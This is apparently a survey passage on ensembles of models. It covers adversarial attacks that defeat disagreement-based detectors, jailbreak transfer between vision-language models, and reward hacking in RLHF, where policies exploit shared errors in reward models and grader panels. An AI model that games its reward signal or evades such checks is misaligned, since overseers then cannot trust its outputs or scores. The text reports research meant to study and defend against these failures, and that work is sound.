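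The search can also fail because the critic lacks the information it needs to disagree. Some developers train a classifier so that its internal features look the same for both sources, hoping that it will work equally well on both. Rosenfeld and Garg explain that this training also removes the information a critic needs to agree on one source and disagree on the other. For classifiers trained this way, the limit based on final outputs held only 75% of the time. The critics found little disagreement even where the classifiers were often wrong.

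A fixed pretrained network can create the same blind spot. Pagliardini and colleagues note that if the network has discarded a feature, no model built on top of it can use that feature to disagree. The search also misses wrong training labels, because any rule that corrects them no longer fits the data.

Rosenfeld and Garg developed a partial check on whether a search was too restricted. They noticed that critics learned to agree with the classifier on the original source quickly if they had enough features and slowly if they had too few. They turned this difference into a score that needs no labels and was roughly related to how close the limit was to the true error. The score can indicate that a critic failed to disagree because it had too few features.

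If a reasonably broad search finds no simple rule under which the classifier would often be wrong, Rosenfeld and Garg consider an accurate classifier more likely than a very complex correct rule. This seems sensible for new ordinary photographs, where the classes mean the same thing and good features probably carry over. It is harder to defend for a new disease or a changed law, where the correct answers may depend on something absent from the training data.

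## Does disagreement expose adversarial examples?

An attacker finds an adversarial example by searching for an input that a model gets wrong, whereas a new disease or a slippery floor makes inputs unfamiliar by accident. Whether disagreement between models exposes the example depends largely on which models the attacker could use in the search.

Suppose a website screens pictures with classifier A and raises an alarm whenever classifier B gives a different answer. An attacker who has a copy of A but not of B can only look for alterations that fool A. Such an alteration avoids the alarm only if it transfers to B and produces the same wrong answer there. An attacker who has both classifiers and knows the alarm rule doesn't have to rely on transfer, and can search directly for an alteration that makes A and B agree on a wrong answer.

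### Two classifiers on paper

In a diagram, a dot represents a photograph of a cat, and a circle around it contains every version of the photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. A straight line represents each classifier, which answers "cat" for images on the dot's side of the line and "dog" for images on the other side.

Suppose networks A and B both classify an image as "cat", and the image is a point on a plane where each network's decision boundary is a straight line one unit away. If the two boundaries are the same line, any step across A's also crosses B's, so every attack that fools A also fools B. If they are at right angles, the shortest step across A's boundary runs parallel to B's and doesn't cross it. B still answers "cat" while A does not, so their disagreement exposes the attack.

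But both classifiers answer "dog" in the region beyond the corner where the lines cross. The corner is √2, or about 1.4, units from the dot, so if the circle has a radius of 1.5, an attacker who knows both lines can always reach this region and avoid the alarm. The attacker who takes the shortest step across A's line still sets it off every time. Disagreement stops both attackers only if the region where both classifiers are wrong lies outside the circle, for example because the lines are on opposite sides of the dot.

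Adding members to an ensemble only slowly increases the size of the alteration an attacker needs to fool all of them. A picture has thousands of pixel values, so many boundaries can be at right angles to one another. If k such boundaries are straight and each is one unit from the original picture, the nearest point beyond all of them is √k units away. An attacker therefore needs an alteration three times as large to fool nine members as to fool one, and ten times as large to fool a hundred.

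Real boundaries are curved, so the attacker has to search for the region where every member is wrong. He, Wei and colleagues used an objective of this general form:

size of the alteration² + c × the members' total loss on the attacker's chosen answer

The loss is low when a member gives the chosen answer with confidence, and c sets how much this matters compared with keeping the alteration small. An optimiser changes the picture step by step to reduce the sum. (Training a language model to score well on several reward models at once is a similar search, even though nobody intends an attack.)

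### Why attacks on one model fool another

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many directions of attack two networks share. They built a set of changes to the picture, at right angles to one another, that all pointed partly along the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises a network's loss fastest. If each change must have at least a fraction α of the effect of moving straight along the gradient, there can be at most 1/α² of them. At α = 0.2, the limit is 25.

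For two simple networks that read handwritten digits, an average of 44 such changes fooled the first network, and 25 of them also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the changes fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. An attacker therefore doesn't need to find one exact change that works on both. For two convolutional networks, about 15 changes fooled the first and only two of them also fooled the second, although random mixtures still fooled the second 63% of the time.

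Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the networks' boundaries were. In the direction of an attack, the average distance was 1.64 from a digit to one network's boundary and 0.32 from there to a second network's. An attacker who makes the alteration about a fifth larger than needed to fool the first network will therefore often fool both. Training the second network on adversarial examples increased the gap to 0.63, still too little to prevent transfer. The experiment on shared directions allowed alterations of size 5, about three times the distance to the boundary.

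These measurements don't explain why separately trained networks put their boundaries in nearly the same place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that pictures contain patterns, called non-robust features, that help to predict the label but that a tiny alteration can reverse. People don't notice these features, but ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label. Networks trained on similar data therefore learn similar non-robust features, and an alteration that reverses one of these features will affect all the networks.

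Their main experiment tested whether such patterns are really useful:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly so that an ordinary trained network calls it a cat.
3. Label the altered picture "cat", although it still looks like a dog to a person.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

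If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new network should learn nothing useful about real cats. When the classes were chosen at random, it correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, every class had a fixed replacement, so all dogs might be labelled "cats". The visible content then pointed to the wrong answer, but the network was still right 43.7% of the time.

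To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from these pictures. Five architectures are a small sample, but we would expect this result if transfer came from shared features. The mechanism is the same as in the example of cows and camels, except that here people can't see the misleading pattern. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes, and they cite a set built not to transfer, from which networks could not learn a good classifier.

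If attacks transfer because models share features, models that rely on different features should resist each other's attacks. Tramèr and colleagues built such a case from pictures of 3s and 7s. A linear model and a quadratic model were both more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of attacks transferred between them. The researchers then gave two central pixels values with opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. This relationship predicts the digit perfectly, but only the quadratic model can use it. Small alterations still fooled the model they were designed for, but no longer fooled the other. However, applying both alterations to the same picture fooled both models.

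*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found that random choices in training can change a network's decision boundary enough to determine whether a specific adversarial example transfers. An attacker therefore can't tell from a high average transfer rate whether a particular picture will work.

### A chosen wrong answer transfers less often

Networks that give different wrong answers still disagree, so it matters whether an attacker wants any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack). Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested both kinds of attack with five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. They built attacks using one network, or four at once, and tried them on a network they had not used to build them.

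| Attacker's aim | Networks used to build the attack | How often it worked on an unused network |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | One | 61–95% |
| Any wrong answer | Four | 94–100% |
| A chosen wrong answer | One | 0–4% |
| A chosen wrong answer | Four | 11–46% |

Every targeted attack succeeded on the network it was built for, but a second network disagreed at least 96% of the time. Comparing the two is therefore an excellent way to detect an attacker who wants a specific answer and knows only one network. An attacker with more networks to practise on does much better, even if the defender keeps one secret.

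The untargeted results are harder to interpret. They would be disastrous for a system that relied on the second network for the right answer, but comparing the two networks can still expose the attack if their wrong answers differ. Sometimes the wrong answers match. When Liu and colleagues moved a photograph of an anemone fish along one network's gradient, three other networks all gave "orange" as their first wrong answer. Those three were ResNets of different depths, so they were particularly similar.

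The alterations in these experiments were fairly large. They changed pixels by a root mean square of about 17 to 31 on a scale of 0 to 255, while many later tests allow no pixel to change by more than 8. But the attacks also worked on Clarifai, a commercial service whose models and training data Liu and colleagues didn't know. Of the targeted pictures built using four networks, 76% received irrelevant labels, and 18% received labels close to the chosen one. For pictures built using one network, the figures were 57% and 2%.

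Adversarial examples can also transfer much more easily in one direction than in the other. He et al. tested three detectors of adversarial examples. Images built to evade one detector also evaded another 96% of the time, but images built to evade the second evaded the first only 21% of the time. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) points out that an attacker could exploit this by attacking the ensemble member whose adversarial examples transfer best. A defender who estimates transfer from a randomly chosen member may therefore underestimate the risk.

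### When the attacker knows every member

To avoid detection by disagreement, an attacker who knows every member has to make them all give the same wrong answer. Liu and colleagues optimised their attacks against the average of four networks' predictions, and the individual networks gave the attacker's chosen answer only 63% to 99% of the time. Some of these attacks would have set off a disagreement alarm because the objective didn't require every member to agree.

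He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, added that requirement. They attacked a defence that combines a general digit classifier with 20 specialists, each trained to distinguish only some of the digits. The defence relies on the idea that no attack can fool all the relevant classifiers at once, so an adversarial example should split the vote. Earlier tests with standard attacks had supported that idea.

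He et al. gave each relevant classifier its own term in the objective and picked wrong digits at random as targets. The attack succeeded on every picture they tried. Every classifier that could output the target digit did so, which gave the altered pictures the highest possible confidence.

The alterations had to be 81% larger than for a single classifier, but they were still small. Each digit belongs to the subsets of ten specialists, so the attack had to fool 11 classifiers, including the general one. If their decision boundaries had been straight, equally distant from the original image and at right angles to each other, the alterations would have had to be about 3.3 times as large as for one classifier. They were only 1.8 times as large, which suggests that the specialists shared many weaknesses.

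A second defence, feature squeezing, compares the answers one network gives for three versions of a picture: the original, one with fewer colours and one with smoothed pixels. It flags the picture if the predicted probabilities differ too much. Its developers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on digits against attackers who didn't know about the defence. He et al. again evaded it on every picture. On CIFAR-10, their altered pictures produced less disagreement than the genuine ones, with average scores of 0.168 and 0.225. Lowering the threshold would therefore have raised more false alarms without reliably catching the attacks.

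Warren He and colleagues also combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately, and rejected a picture if any of them flagged it. The average alteration needed to fool the system rose from 0.11 for an undefended network to 0.18, which was still imperceptible. They suspect that the combination helped so little because pictures that evade one detector often evade the others.

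### Training members to have different weaknesses

Those ensembles relied on members that happened to differ. Later defences trained the members together to make attacks transfer less.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). It rewards members for differing in the probabilities they give to wrong classes, while they all still favour the right one. For a picture of a cat, one member might give its remaining probability to "dog", another to "ship" and a third to "truck". If an attack pushes each member to its second choice, they will then give different wrong answers. This also avoids the cost of the diversity rewards described earlier, which can make members less confident in the right answer. The training loss is

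total member loss − α × entropy of the average prediction − β × log(diversity)

Diversity is 1 if the members give their remaining probability to completely different classes, and 0 if two of them divide it in the same proportions. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes. Without it, the best solution would be for every member to give the right class 100% probability, which would leave none to distribute among the other classes.

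*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trains the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses. For example, it slightly alters a picture of a ship so that one member's internal features resemble those it computes for a cat, then trains the other members to keep classifying the picture as a ship. The members take turns, so each learns to resist alterations that exploit the others' non-robust features. Each may still use non-robust features of its own, which helps it stay accurate on ordinary pictures. Yang and colleagues report that attacks on one member almost stopped transferring to the others.

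*TRS* (2021) aims to make the members' gradients perpendicular to each other. Liu and colleagues had already found that their ImageNet networks had almost perpendicular gradients, yet untargeted attacks transferred very well between them. TRS explains that this can happen because a gradient describes a boundary only nearby, so two winding boundaries can stay close together even if their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. The paper proves that perpendicular gradients guarantee low transfer only if the models are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly as the input changes. TRS therefore trains for both properties, and it reports much better results than ADP or DVERGE, including against attackers who know every member.

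Straight boundaries at right angles are the ideal case for this method. The drawing shows this case: an attack on A never fools B, but a slightly larger attack fools both. Low transfer between members is therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker who knows them all. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested ensembles of three networks trained with ADP, DVERGE and TRS. Attacks on one member transferred poorly to the others, but no member was robust to attacks on itself. When the paper tested systems that pick one member at random for each input, an attack designed for such systems consistently outperformed a standard one, by large margins for DVERGE and TRS.

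### How the defences fared in stronger tests

Researchers usually report accuracy under attack, the share of pictures that a system still classifies correctly after an attacker alters them within a fixed limit. A weak attack makes this figure too high. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences whose developers had already tried to test them with attacks designed specifically against them.

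ADP was one of the 13. In its original evaluation, the main attacks took only ten steps. Larger steps reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and taking 250 of them reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack from different starting points reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered picture and moves back towards the original, reduced it to zero.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* also covers EMPIR, a majority vote among three networks that use different numerical precision. Its developers had reported 13.5% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack on the networks' average prediction reduced accuracy to 1.5% while changing each pixel by at most 0.031.

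A more recent defence, *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024) by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, builds an ensemble inside one network. The network classifies several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, using features from several of its layers. It adjusts the layers' scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. It then gives each class its third-highest score across the layers, so fooling one or two layers shouldn't change the answer. Without any training on adversarial examples, it was 62% accurate on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks.

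Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defence's apparent robustness came largely from gradient masking. Its random noise and scoring rule made the gradient unreliable, so attacks missed adversarial examples that existed. When they tested the original attack on a modified network for which an adversarial example always exists, it found one only 60% of the time.

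Their own attack averaged the gradient over many random runs. They also built the adversarial examples on a copy of the system that simply averaged the layers' scores, then tried them on the real system. This reduced accuracy far more than attacking the real system directly, so transferring examples from a copy can help even an attacker who has full knowledge of the system. Further adjustments lowered accuracy to 11%.

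The table compares these results. The limit is the largest permitted change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The third row is for a defence that combines the outputs of several networks into an error-correcting code.

| Defence | Limit | Accuracy in the earlier test | Accuracy in the stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
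| Error-correcting code | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, CIFAR-100 | 0.031 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

Attacks also need to be checked for errors. An earlier version of the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues gave wrong results because of a bug, found by Fort, that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The figures in the table come from the corrected version, which tested 100 pictures from each collection.

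The figures in the table all measure whether the combined answer is right, not whether the members agree. An attack can make an average or majority wrong while some members still give the right answer, and a detector that flags any disagreement would catch it. *On Adaptive Attacks* leaves as an exercise for the reader whether the error-correcting code would be more robust if the system rejected every input on which the bits did not all agree. The results from He and colleagues are more direct evidence about such detectors, and they are discouraging, although they come from small images and old networks.

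Randomised smoothing, one kind of ensemble, does offer a guarantee. A single network classifies perhaps a thousand copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and the system combines the answers. Because the defender chooses the noise, they can calculate its effect. If a large enough majority of the answers agree, then no sufficiently small alteration to the picture would have changed the result, apart from a small chance of sampling error. This guarantee doesn't require different networks to make independent errors, but it doesn't show that the original answer was right. The guarantees for arbitrary test inputs described earlier do limit wrong answers, but only by letting the system abstain.

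### Transfer between current models

Newer models that handle both pictures and text don't simply repeat the pattern of the ImageNet networks. They typically use a vision encoder to turn a picture into features that a language model can use. Models may differ in their encoder, language model or way of connecting the two.

Some image attacks have failed to transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) discusses jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Image jailbreaks that earlier researchers built on eight vision-language models at once showed little or no transfer to other models. In the work of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, attacks built on four networks fooled a fifth almost every time. But *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* also tested attacks on the text input of 16 vision-language models, and these succeeded up to 100%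 of the time on models not used to build them. Transfer seemed stronger between models that contained the same language model.

A second model might therefore be a good check on attacks through pictures but a poor one on attacks through text. If a jailbreak works on only one of two models, the other refuses, and the difference is easy to detect. If it works on both, both comply, though the wording of their answers may differ.

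The vision encoder seems to explain part of the variation in how well image attacks transfer. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) found that targeted attacks transferred notably better between models with similar encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and that results otherwise varied drastically. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that different encoders rely on different regions of the same picture, so an alteration aimed at one encoder may miss the regions that matter to another. Even within one model, the regions that mattered most to the encoder were not always the ones the whole model used to produce its answer.

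Two models with the same encoder are therefore a poor choice for checking each other's answers about pictures, even if their language models differ. Attack transfer between two models also has to be tested in both directions. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tested four models that match pictures with text, including two versions of CLIP, and found that good transfer from one model to another did not imply good transfer in the opposite direction.

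Adversarial examples may also fail to transfer because of limits in the attack that produced them. The same paper introduces a method whose examples transfer well to models it had no access to, and *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports highly transferable attacks on frontier multimodal models. Zhang and colleagues note that the multi-resolution idea behind *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, which failed as a strong defence, can also be used to make adversarial images that transfer to models such as GPT-4.

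## Do ensembles of reward models stop a policy from exploiting their errors?

A reward model is a network that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the network to give that answer the higher score. The difference between the scores determines the predicted probability:

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(score 2 − score 1))

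A lead of two points, for example, means 88%.

Developers then use the scores to improve another language model, called the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy's weights so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. Both methods favour good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates. With enough optimisation, the score keeps rising while the true quality stops improving and often falls. This is called over-optimisation, and it is a form of reward hacking. Even without an attacker, training moves the policy towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

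In *Rubric Dropout*, for example, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that was not used in training, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. The score it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%.

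An ensemble can help if the answers that one reward model overrates get sensible scores from the others.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores R₁, …, R_k that k members give an answer:

- mean: (R₁ + … + R_k) / k
- worst case: the minimum of R₁, …, R_k
- uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ × variance of R₁, …, R_k

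Here λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. The table applies the rules to two answers with invented scores from three members.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 5, 3 | 6 | 3 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| B | 6, 5, 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

The mean selects A, mostly because the first member scores it so highly. The minimum selects B. The uncertainty-weighted rule selects A with the small penalty and B with the large one. The cautious rules prevent a mistake if the first member overrates A, but they reject the better answer if the other two underrate it.

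The variance penalty can also behave strangely. Suppose a third answer scores 13, 6 and 5. Every member prefers it to B, but with λ = 0.5 its combined score is only 1.7, because the rule penalises unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

combined score = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

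This approaches the mean when β is large and the minimum when β is close to zero. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The full formula always rises when a member's score rises, so it would never rank the third answer below B.

None of these rules can detect an error that all the members share. If every member overrates B by 5 points, B's mean and minimum scores both rise by 5 and the variance stays the same, so every rule in the table chooses B.

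### An experiment in which ensembles worked well

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters to compare pairs of answers, and flipped 25% of its labels at random to imitate disagreement among raters. They then trained five much smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on the resulting labels. The five differed only in their fine-tuning seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

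In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles improved the large model's final score over a single small model by up to about 75% with flipped verdicts and about 30% without them. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation in either case, but the mean did when there were flipped verdicts.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't stop it until the researchers added a small penalty for moving away from the original policy (a KL penalty). A weight of 0.01 was enough and reduced performance by almost nothing. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

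Training against the mean apparently moved the policy towards answers that only some members overrated, which suggests why the cautious rules helped. With flipped verdicts, this training raised the variance of the members' scores to about 2.5 times its starting value, while the variance penalty limited the increase to about 20%.

However, the experiment may have made ensembles look more effective than they would be with real raters. Random flips don't favour any particular kind of answer, so the members are unlikely to learn the same wrong preference from them. Real raters may consistently favour something irrelevant, such as length, and the members could all learn that preference.

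### Pretraining seeds and shared errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and varied the ensemble members more. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The pretraining seed determined both a model's starting weights and the sample of text it was pretrained on. This let them compare ensembles of five whose members shared a pretraining seed with ensembles of five whose members didn't.

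Before combining the scores, Eisenstein and colleagues had to put them on a common scale. Adding the same number to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its predictions, so ordinary training leaves the zero point arbitrary. The minimum score could then just come from whichever member has the lowest zero point. To prevent this, they added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

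All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on data similar to their training data, but they gave different answers the highest score. When the largest models scored 16 summaries of a Reddit post, two models that shared their pretraining gave the same summary the top score 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two that didn't.

This extra diversity helped. Each method chose the best of 64 summaries, and a still larger reward model compared the choice with a summary from the original policy. The larger model preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% when an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds did, and 90.0% when an ensemble with different pretraining seeds did. Both ensembles ranked summaries by their members' mean score. Using the minimum instead lowered the last figure to 88.3%, a smaller gap than the one between the two ensembles.

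Even the more diverse ensembles could fail under strong optimisation. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's score from −0.40 to −1.78 for policies trained on a single model. For policies trained on the mean of an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, the score fell only from −0.37 to −0.82, so the ensemble prevented most of the damage. These figures may be too favourable, because the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. A separate language model that hadn't seen this data detected more reward hacking.

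Lists are a clear example of a shared error. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Training against three of the five members individually had much the same effect. Since these members all rewarded lists, combining their scores couldn't remove this bias.

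In the summarisation task, the ensemble's policy wrote summaries twice as long as before. People had preferred slightly longer summaries in the training data, but the data gives little evidence about much longer ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way once the policy moves far from the data. If so, their disagreement stays low where a warning is most needed.

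### Why more members don't remove a shared error

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with a theoretical analysis of reward models drawn independently from one training process. It compares the optimal policy for the ensemble's mean score with the optimal policy for the process's average reward model. The gap in quality between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of ensemble members. A large enough ensemble therefore gives the ideal policy if the average reward model is right, but if that model scores lists too highly, adding members only reproduces the bias more exactly.

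Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider best-of-K selection. If the error in the ensemble's mean score has variance v and isn't too prone to extreme values, then the average amount by which the ensemble overrates the answer it picks is at most

√(2v × log K)

plus any constant error that applies to every answer to the prompt. Going from 32 candidates to 1,024 doubles log K and so raises this limit by about 41%. Adding members lowers v, but only down to the part of the error that they share.

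Afrin and Shihab estimate that a panel of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If all the members are equally accurate, the formula for the effective number of votes implies an error correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, four members would lower the limit by about 18%, and no number of members could lower it by more than about 25%. The true correlation may be smaller, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned model, and they prove that random mistakes by such a reference look exactly like errors that all the members share. The scores alone aren't enough to determine the true correlation, because a shared error and a real difference in quality produce the same scores.

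In a separate test on school mathematics problems, ensembles of five reward models overestimated the quality of the answers they selected less than single models did, and they selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often. No other rule for combining scores clearly beat the mean. But only 3% of the policy's attempts were correct, which left little room for the rules to differ.

Ensemble members that share most of their weights take less compute to train but are likely to share more errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three scoring layers did about as well as three full reward models. However, the scoring layers cannot use information that their shared features leave out.

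An alternative is to penalise unfamiliar answers directly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lowers the reward when an answer's internal features are far from those of the original policy's answers. This penalty can apply even when every reward model agrees, so it could limit exploitation of errors the models share. But it could also penalise answers that are unusual because they are better.

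### Panels of graders in current training

Many developers now use general-purpose language models as graders, which makes it easy to build a panel from different companies' models. Whether such a panel helps depends on whether its members share the same errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. An older one favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, so an ensemble of both kinds might cancel some of this bias. But all five preferred a wrong answer stated confidently to the same answer with an expression of doubt, so averaging their scores would preserve that preference.

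In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical questions, using other language models to grade its answers against a rubric. The resulting policy scored 0.296 on a medical test when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the only grader and 0.338 when DeepSeek-V3.1 was. Training on the average of the two graders' scores gave 0.307, worse than using DeepSeek alone. The researchers then ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the graders disagreed most, by giving each the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, and the test score rose to 0.347.

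So disagreement was useful for discarding unreliable rewards, although the gain over the better grader was small. A version that also gave more weight to confident graders reached 0.364 with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini. However, GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, so the policy may partly have learned to produce outputs that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

Ignoring disputed answers can't remove a preference that both graders share. Before training, 4% of the model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training with a single grader, the share rose to 16% with Gemini, 43% with GPT-4o-mini and 76% with DeepSeek.

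Another approach varies the criteria instead of the graders. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, which works like an ensemble of rubrics without any extra grading. On science questions, this raised the average score the stronger grader gave late in training from 50.4% to about 57%. The score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

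A rubric can lead all the graders that use it to make the same error. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical questions with one strong grader, then had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare its answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

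On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers had become more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85) and much less concise (−2.91). About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for making true claims or leaving out something unwanted. Using all three models as graders during training would probably not have prevented this, because each would have applied the same incomplete rubric, just as teams that write separate programs from one faulty specification all work from the same faults.

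## How often do different language models give the same wrong answer?

Graders that use the same faulty rubric can make the same mistakes, and language models also share errors on ordinary questions. How many errors a comparison of two models would miss depends on how often both are wrong and, when they are, how often their wrong answers match. Researchers mostly measure these rates with multiple-choice exams, where it is easy to tell whether two wrong answers are the same.

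### Two models at a time

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the published answers of hundreds of models on two leaderboards. One, HELM, had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The other, run by the company Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On the Hugging Face questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Almost every pair of models matched more often than random picks would.

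These figures cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they are not false-agreement rates.

When two models both answered a question wrongly, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if both were accurate overall. In a regression by Kim and colleagues, the wrong answers of two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 percentage points more often on HELM and 5 points more often on the Hugging Face questions. Having the same developer added 2 points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset that included architecture.

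Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It uses the same formula as error consistency, κ, but doesn't count two different wrong answers as a match. Observed agreement is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its stated probabilities. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂ on questions with m options, then

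chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

Suppose two models agree on 75% of ten-option questions. If each is right half the time, they would agree on 28% by chance, and their similarity score is 0.65. If each is right 80% of the time, they would agree on 64% by chance, and their score is 0.30. More accurate models therefore have to agree much more often to get the same score.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity still rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis in their paper suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse.

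Models also share errors outside exams, although the extent is harder to judge. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with people's. The errors of models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this may come from flaws in the human ratings, because if a person rated a résumé too harshly, every model would seem too generous. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. An unlikely outcome can make all forecasters wrong in the same direction, but this affects people too, and the paper gives a typical correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 for them.

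### Panels of judges

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the most common answer among 100 human annotators. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Rewording the prompt or making the models' answers more random hardly changed the 2.18 figure. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

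The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and this answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli estimates that unanimous answers from independent judges would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, including these 29, where comparing their answers would not have revealed the mistake.

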